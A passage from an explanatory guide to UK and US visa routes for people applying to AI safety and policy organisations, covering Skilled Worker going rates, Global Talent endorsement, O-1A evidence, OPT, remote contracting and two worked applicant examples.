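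| Occupation code | Going rate, 37.5 hours | Going rate, 40 hours | Is £55,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2493, public relations professionals, including social media managers | £37,000 | About £39,500 | Yes; the £41,700 minimum applies |
| 2439, including policy officers | £56,600 | About £60,400 | No, unless the applicant qualifies for a discount |
| 3543, project support officers | £33,900 | About £36,200 | The pay is enough, but the code is closed to most new applicants |

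The communications associate would manage social media, write content and monitor the press, so code 2493 seems the best fit. On that basis, CLTR could sponsor the job if it has a licence and the applicant meets the other conditions. These include English at level B2, roughly upper intermediate, which new Skilled Worker applicants have needed since 8 January 2026, according to JMW's *Autumn Immigration Changes*.

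A policy officer on the same £55,000 salary would fall short of the required rate by £1,600 in a 37.5-hour week and by about £5,400 in a 40-hour week. A relevant PhD outside science and technology would cut the 40-hour rate by 10%, to about £54,300, so £55,000 would just be enough. The operations associate job might fail the skill rule instead. If its duties match those of a project support officer, most new applicants would be ineligible even at a higher salary. CLTR does not say whether this is why it ruled out sponsorship.

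Lewis Silkin's *Analysis of spring 2026 UK immigration rule changes for employers* (2026) describes a new rule that, after the visa is granted, a sponsored worker's pay in each pay period must cover the going rate for every hour worked. An employer whose offer is close to the minimum can therefore add few paid hours without raising the salary.

Over three years, the Immigration Skills Charge would come to £1,440 at the small and charitable rate or £3,960 at the large-employer rate, about 0.9% or 2.4% of the £165,000 the worker would earn. CLTR would probably pay the lower rate because of its small size. Its adverts on CharityJob list it as a non-charity employer, with 6 to 10 staff in an advert from early June 2026 and 21 to 50 in later ones. At either rate, the charge is a weak reason to reject a strong candidate for a permanent job.

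### AI companies and nonprofits in the US

A US employer that is willing to sponsor a visa may still be unable to get one. In its standard job adverts in 2025, Anthropic said that it sponsored visas and retained an immigration lawyer to help, but that it could not succeed for every role and candidate. This is much better for applicants than the terms of its fellowship. But because Anthropic is a company, a new H-1B worker would normally have to go through the quota, and a job offer does not guarantee a place in it.

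Nonprofits vary more. GovAI rarely sponsors visas in the US, according to its research fellow page. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, was more open in its *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager* advert. It could hire remotely in most countries and described sponsorship as "potentially available" for people willing to move to Washington, London or the Bay Area. The ideal start date was April or May 2026, but a new H-1B under the annual quota could not have begun before October. A successful applicant abroad would probably have had to start remotely or use another visa.

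The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has sought H-1B workers for both technical and non-technical jobs. Ellis, a company that sells immigration services, summarises the center's filings with the Department of Labor on its page *Center for AI Safety — Visa Sponsorship*. The center filed three Labor Condition Applications, the wage attestations that come before an H-1B petition, in 2023 and two in 2025. Two of the five positions were for research engineers, and the others were for project managers and a programme director.

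Ellis labels the center an H-1B sponsor on this basis, but the data show only that it took an early step towards sponsorship. They do not show whether USCIS approved the petitions, whether the workers were new to the US, or whether the center would do the same for another job. The page lists no applications for 2024 and no filings for the labour certification that most employers need to sponsor a worker for a green card (US permanent residence). Someone who wants to settle in the US should ask about green card sponsorship separately.

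### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's closest US counterpart. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and federal hiring rules apply to its staff jobs. A 1976 executive order generally limits the competitive civil service, which covers most federal jobs, to US citizens and nationals. Agencies can make limited exceptions, for example when they cannot find a qualified citizen.

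Foreign applicants can therefore assume that a CAISI staff job is closed to them unless the advert says otherwise. An H-1B or a green card gives permission to work but not citizenship. A British researcher with a green card could work at Anthropic without sponsorship and still be ineligible for CAISI. The Brazilian engineer has a better chance at AISI, whose published policy allows people of almost any nationality in technical roles.

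### What to ask a recruiter, and when

Applicants should raise anything that could rule them out before they do a work test. A short email is enough, for example: "I am an Indian citizen living in Delhi and would need a Skilled Worker visa. Can you sponsor this post?" GovAI invites people to get in touch if location constraints might affect their application, and CLTR encourages people with questions to write in its adverts for communications roles.

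| When | UK employer | US employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | Can you sponsor this post? Does it have a nationality rule, a vetting level or a minimum period of residence? | Can you sponsor this post? Must the applicant be a US citizen? |
| Before a long work test or final interview | Which four-digit occupation code would you use? What are the weekly hours and the basic salary without allowances? | Would you use the quota? If you are exempt, has USCIS approved an exempt petition from you before? |
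| At the offer stage | When will you issue the certificate of sponsorship? Which costs will you refund? | Which wage level would you register, and what happens if the draw fails? |
| Before resigning or moving | Is the offer conditional on vetting, and can I start before it finishes? | Has USCIS approved the petition, and can I start from abroad if the visa is late? |

The guidance *Skilled Worker visa* tells people with a job offer to ask the employer for the occupation code. Asking earlier can prevent a wasted interview, especially when the salary is close to a going rate. Applicants abroad may also want to ask where interviews will take place. CLTR held final interviews for its operations associate job in person in London about three weeks after applications closed, which could leave little time to get a visitor visa.

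A candidate for a quota H-1B who gets an offer in April has usually missed that year's March registration and could not start until October of the following year.

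## What to do when the employer will not sponsor

An employer that refuses to sponsor a visa may still hire someone who already has permission to work or can get it on their own. This is the first option to check because it requires little from the employer. The next is a US visa outside the H-1B quota, though some of these still need the employer's help. Working from abroad avoids the visa problem but raises questions of tax and employment law.

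### UK visas that a person can get alone

| Visa | Who qualifies | Length | Usual decision time | Cost, before the £1,035-a-year health surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | People in the UK on a Student visa who have completed an eligible degree there | 2 years, falling to 18 months for applications from 1 January 2027; 3 years after a PhD | 8 weeks | £880 in 2025 |
| High Potential Individual (HPI) | People with a degree from a listed foreign university, awarded in the past five years | 2 years; 3 after a PhD | 3 weeks from abroad | £880 in 2025, plus £252 for the degree check |
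| Global Talent | Recognised or potential leaders in research, the arts or digital technology | Up to 5 years, renewable | 2 to 5 weeks for most research endorsements, then 3 weeks from abroad or 8 in the UK | £766 in mid-2026 |

The Graduate visa allows almost any job, including self-employment, with no minimum salary. Graduates must apply from inside the UK before their Student visa expires, and after their university has told the Home Office that they completed the course. They cannot extend the visa or get it twice.

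The HPI visa gives similar freedom to graduates of leading universities outside the UK. The university must be on the Home Office's list for the year it awarded the degree. The first list, in 2022, had no universities in Africa, India or Latin America. The government lengthened the list in November 2025 but capped the route at 8,000 applications a year. A strong research record cannot make up for a degree from an unlisted university, and people who have already had a Graduate visa are ineligible.

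### Global Talent and the endorsed-funder path

The Global Talent visa has no minimum salary or language test, and holders can change jobs without telling the Home Office, according to the government guide *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. Most applicants first need an endorsement, which means an approved body has decided that they are a leader or potential leader in their field. UKRI's *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK* describes four ways for researchers to get an endorsement: a research job at an approved institution, a recognised fellowship, work on a grant from an endorsed funder, or peer review.

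The endorsed-funder path is open to some people early in their careers. It works as follows:

1. **Check the funder.** The grant must come from a funder on UKRI's list, be worth at least £30,000 and last at least two years. The funder must have awarded it in open competition or, for a large institutional award, review it periodically.
2. **Check the host.** The organisation that employs or hosts the researcher must be on a separate UKRI list.
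3. **Check the role.** Researchers need a PhD or equivalent experience. Specialists who contribute essential technical skills can qualify with a bachelor's degree and some research experience, according to the University of Bath's *Applying for a Global Talent visa*. Either must normally spend at least half their time on the grant and have at least a year left on their contract.
4. **Collect two documents.** The first is the award letter, which names the person or the post. The second is a declaration from the host's head of human resources that the person is essential to the work. If the grant application did not name the person, the host must also describe how it recruited them.
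5. **Apply for endorsement.** This costs £561, and a decision usually takes up to two weeks.
6. **Apply for the visa.** This costs £205, and the applicant must do it within three months of the endorsement.

A three-year visa costs £3,871 with the health surcharge. Applicants choose the length, so someone short of money can take a shorter visa and renew it. Refunds may be available. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) reported in January that academics in AI could have their visa fees refunded. Osborne Clarke's *Employment and pensions* describes a separate fund, open until 1 March 2027, for growing companies in technology and two other sectors.

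On 6 August 2026 the government added more than 100 companies to the host list, which until then had consisted mainly of universities and research institutes (Ingham, 2026, *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list*). A company on the list does not need a sponsor licence to hire this way, according to *Global Talent Visa Endorsed Funder Route Expanded to More Businesses* (Ali, 2026). But the researcher must still work on a qualifying grant, and research that an AI company pays for from its own revenue would not meet that condition.

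No specialist AI safety organisation appears in the 29 May 2026 version of the *UKRI list of approved research organisations*. GovAI, CLTR, AISI and Google DeepMind are absent. The list does include every UK university, the Alan Turing Institute, RAND Europe and Chatham House, some of which employ people on AI safety or governance. Bionow's *Global Talent Visa expanded to innovative research businesses* names companies added in August, including drug developers and manufacturers but no AI safety group. Applicants should search the current list for the employer's legal name.

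The funder list has no dedicated AI safety funder either. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder, is missing from both the May 2025 version of *UK Research and Innovation endorsed funders* and the later additions recorded in *UKRI endorsement* (2020, last updated March 2026). Public money for safety research is more promising, because the list covers UKRI itself, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded the Safeguarded AI programme, and all UK ministerial departments. AISI is part of one of those departments, so an AISI grant to a university team could count if the department formally makes the award and it lasts two years.

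The UK government widened the job-offer path to a Global Talent visa earlier in 2026 to cover all PhD-level jobs whose main purpose is research, according to *A More Purposeful UK Immigration System* (Muquit, 2026). A postdoctoral researcher at Oxford may therefore qualify through the appointment, even if a philanthropic grant to the university pays for it. In its *Global Talent update*, the University of Oxford encourages departments to consider the fast-track routes before Skilled Worker sponsorship and describes Global Talent as often cheaper.

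Someone without a suitable job or grant can ask for peer review, which requires a CV and a letter of recommendation but no job offer. The review usually takes five weeks. A recent graduate with one or two papers could easily fail it. An employer or funder that is missing from the lists can be nominated to UKRI, but the decision may not come in time for a candidate who already has an offer.

People already in the UK can extend their stay by applying for the visa before their current permission expires, but applying for endorsement alone does not extend it. They can submit both applications together, though the Home Office may reject the visa application if the endorsement fails.

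Erdoğan notes in *Global Talent Visa Expansion* that researchers endorsed by UKRI can apply to settle after three years if they meet the residence, English and earnings conditions. In November 2025 the government proposed longer waits for most visa holders, so anyone relying on the three-year period should check that it still holds before applying.

### US visas outside the H-1B quota

The O-1A is for people of extraordinary ability in science, education or business. It has no quota or lottery, and the H-1B fees do not apply to it. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria. USCIS then considers whether the evidence as a whole shows that the person is among the small percentage at the top of the field. The table applies the criteria to a hypothetical safety researcher, two years out of a master's degree, with two papers at major machine learning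 conferences.

| Evidence | What she might offer | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised prizes | A best-paper award | Good if she has one, but few people do |
| Membership that requires outstanding achievement | Ordinary membership of a professional society | Does not count |
| Published material about her work | A news article that discusses her paper and names her | Possible |
| Judging others' work | Completed peer reviews for a major conference | Good |
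| Original contributions of major significance | A benchmark that other labs use, with independent letters | Difficult, but persuasive |
| Scholarly articles | Her two conference papers | Good |
| A critical role at a distinguished organisation | A detailed letter about a project she led | Possible |
| High pay | An offer well above the norm for the job and area | Better at an AI company than at a nonprofit |

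Her papers and reviews could meet two tests, so the case depends on the third test and the overall judgment. Even if she meets all three tests, two years of research may be too little for the overall judgment. A heavily used benchmark would help with both.

A US employer or agent has to file the O-1A petition, because applicants cannot file for themselves. An agent still needs evidence of the work that the employer is offering, so the O-1A will not help if the employer refuses all paperwork. Some employers that avoid the H-1B because of the lottery may be willing to help with an O-1A.

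Under the April 2024 fee schedule, the basic petition costs $1,055, or $530 for a small employer or nonprofit, and companies pay up to $600 more. Since March 2026, getting a decision within 15 business days has cost another $2,965. Lawyers often charge another several thousand dollars, and assembling the evidence can take months.

Citizens of a few countries have simpler options that require a suitable job offer but not a place in the H-1B lottery. Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN visa for listed professions, Australians the E-3, and Chileans and Singaporeans the H-1B1.

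Foreign students in the US can use Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows up to 12 months of work in their field of study. Graduates in eligible science, technology, engineering and maths subjects can add 24 months. The employer does not have to file a petition, but during the extension it must use the government's E-Verify system and sign a training plan. Students usually apply between 90 days before and 60 days after their programme ends, and a late approval can delay the start of the job. Many public policy degrees do not qualify for the extension, so students should check their degree's official subject code.

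The two-year STEM OPT extension matters most to people who want to stay in the United States. Someone who graduates in May 2027 with an eligible degree could enter the H-1B draw in March 2028, 2029 and 2030. With only 12 months of OPT, they would get one draw. At the 30.58% chance that DHS projected for Level II pay, three independent draws would give about a 67% chance of at least one selection.

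The US government has also proposed charging schools fees in connection with OPT. Schools would not owe these fees until the government adopts them in a final rule. Students can ask their university's international office whether that has happened and whether the university would pass on the cost.

### Working from abroad

An organisation can often pay someone who stays in a country where they already have the right to work. IAPS and GovAI, for example, have recently advertised roles open to some remote candidates. Early in its history, the Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR.AI) offered to pay people abroad as contractors, but its policy may have changed since.

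**Contracting** is the quickest arrangement. The worker signs a contract for services, sends invoices and handles their own tax and social insurance. A US organisation generally does not withhold US income tax from a foreign contractor who does all the work outside the US, but it needs a form confirming the person's foreign status.

The main risk of contracting is misclassification, which is treating someone as a contractor when they are legally an employee. A person who works fixed hours under a manager, for one organisation and with no end date, may count as an employee in many countries. The organisation could then owe back taxes, holiday pay and penalties. Contracting suits a defined project, such as building an evaluation in four months, better than an open-ended staff job.

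**An employer of record** reduces this risk by legally employing the worker in their own country and charging the organisation for it. In 2025, large providers advertised this for about $600 a month, on top of salary and employer taxes. Setup typically takes days or weeks. The worker gets a payslip and local employment rights. Some providers do not cover every country, and the organisation may still owe local business tax if the worker signs contracts or runs an office for it.

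**A research grant** removes the need for an employer. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has supported individual safety researchers. Grants suit people with a project of their own, but they are usually short, decisions can take months, and the recipient may owe income tax. A grant is not a work visa, so a researcher who wants to use one to work in London still needs immigration permission that covers the research.

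Time zones limit all three arrangements. Lagos is at most an hour ahead of London but nine hours ahead of San Francisco in winter. A researcher in Lagos who finishes at 6 pm overlaps for one hour with a Californian team that starts at 8 am. For a researcher in Delhi, that team's day starts at 9:30 pm.

Travelling on a tourist visa does not solve the problem. Visitors to the US can attend meetings and conferences but cannot take up ordinary employment, even if they are called contractors. Visitors to the UK may do some remote work for an overseas employer, provided it is not the main purpose of the trip, but may not work for a UK organisation. Breaking these rules can lead to removal and future visa refusals. Osborne Clarke reports that a reform extends liability for right-to-work checks along supply chains from 1 October, which gives UK organisations more reason to check contractors' status.

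### Could safety organisations share a visa service?

One proposal is for AI safety organisations to share a visa service, so that a ten-person charity would not have to learn the immigration rules just to make one hire. The service could keep lawyers on retainer, prepare licence applications, identify occupation codes and assess O-1A evidence. It would help most when an employer refuses to sponsor because it lacks time or experience.

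An employer cannot hand its legal duties as a sponsor to another organisation. A UK Skilled Worker sponsor must offer a genuine job, keep records and report changes such as an early departure. It generally cannot sponsor someone merely to fill a routine post at another organisation, so a central body generally could not hold one licence and lend staff to the others. In the US, an H-1B employer makes its own promises about wages and working conditions. Each organisation would therefore need its own licence or petition and would be responsible for any mistakes in it.

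Employers can share a sponsor more easily for temporary placements than for permanent jobs. IREX already sponsors J-1 researchers for other hosts, and UKRI has approved organisations as different as Arm and the Institute for Fiscal Studies to sponsor individual visas under its exchange schemes. According to Ingham, the UK government also plans to open one of these schemes, which covers placements of up to two years in critical technologies, to more companies in fields such as AI. A shared sponsor for fellowships is therefore plausible, though a serious breach at one host could endanger visas at the others. For permanent jobs, a shared advice service is more realistic than a shared sponsor and would be cheaper to try.

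### A machine learning graduate in Nigeria

One example is an applicant in Lagos who has a bachelor's degree from a Nigerian university, one workshop paper and a year's experience as a research engineer. He cannot get a UK Graduate visa because he did not study in the UK. His university is probably not on the High Potential Individual (HPI) visa list for his graduation year, but he should check.

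An applicant whose employer will not sponsor them may still be able to get a UK Global Talent visa through a different job. For example, a UK university might need a research engineer for a three-year AI safety project funded by UKRI. If the award letter includes the post, the applicant could apply as a specialist without a PhD. The endorsement and visa would take about five weeks once they had the documents, and a two-year visa would cost £2,836 with the health surcharge. The application would fail if a grant from an unlisted foundation funded the post, or if UKRI decided that the work was routine support. Le360's *UK expands Global Talent visa* (2026) reports that African researchers remain underrepresented on the route.

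His US options are worse. The December 2025 proclamation suspended student, exchange and visitor visas for Nigerians, which closes the usual route to OPT while it remains in force. It did not suspend O-1A visas, but one workshop paper is far too little evidence to qualify for one.

While he applies for UK jobs, he could work from Lagos for a London organisation, as a contractor on a fixed project or through an employer of record for a longer one. He should set aside money for Nigerian tax if nobody withholds it. Two or three published papers and some conference reviewing would also strengthen a later peer-review or O-1A application.

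### A policy researcher finishing a UK master's degree

One applicant, an Indian citizen, began a one-year master's in London in September 2025 and submitted her dissertation in September 2026. Her Student visa expires at the end of January 2027. She can get a two-year Graduate visa if she applies by 31 December 2026, or an 18-month one if she applies in January. The health surcharge is £2,070 for the longer visa and £1,552.50 for the shorter one. She should not apply until her university has reported that she completed the course, so she should ask now when it will send the report.

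If a government or international agency paid for her degree within the past year, she may also need its written consent. Until she has the new visa, she cannot work as a contractor because Student visa holders may not be self-employed.

The Graduate visa would let her take a job like CLTR's operations associate post, which did not offer sponsorship. By September 2027 she would also have lived in the UK for two years, the usual minimum AISI gives for CTC and SC vetting.

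Sponsorship may then be easier for her than for most applicants. As a recent student, she could use the new-entrant discount, which cuts the going rate for a policy officer on a 40-hour week from about £60,400 to about £42,300, so a £55,000 salary would be enough. After 18 months on a Graduate visa, she could have up to two and a half years at the reduced rate before an employer had to pay the full rate.

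An applicant should ask whether the employer will sponsor a visa before accepting a first job. If the employer says it never will, she can still take the job, but she should start looking for an employer licensed to sponsor, or a research job that qualifies for the Global Talent visa, at least six months before her current visa ends.
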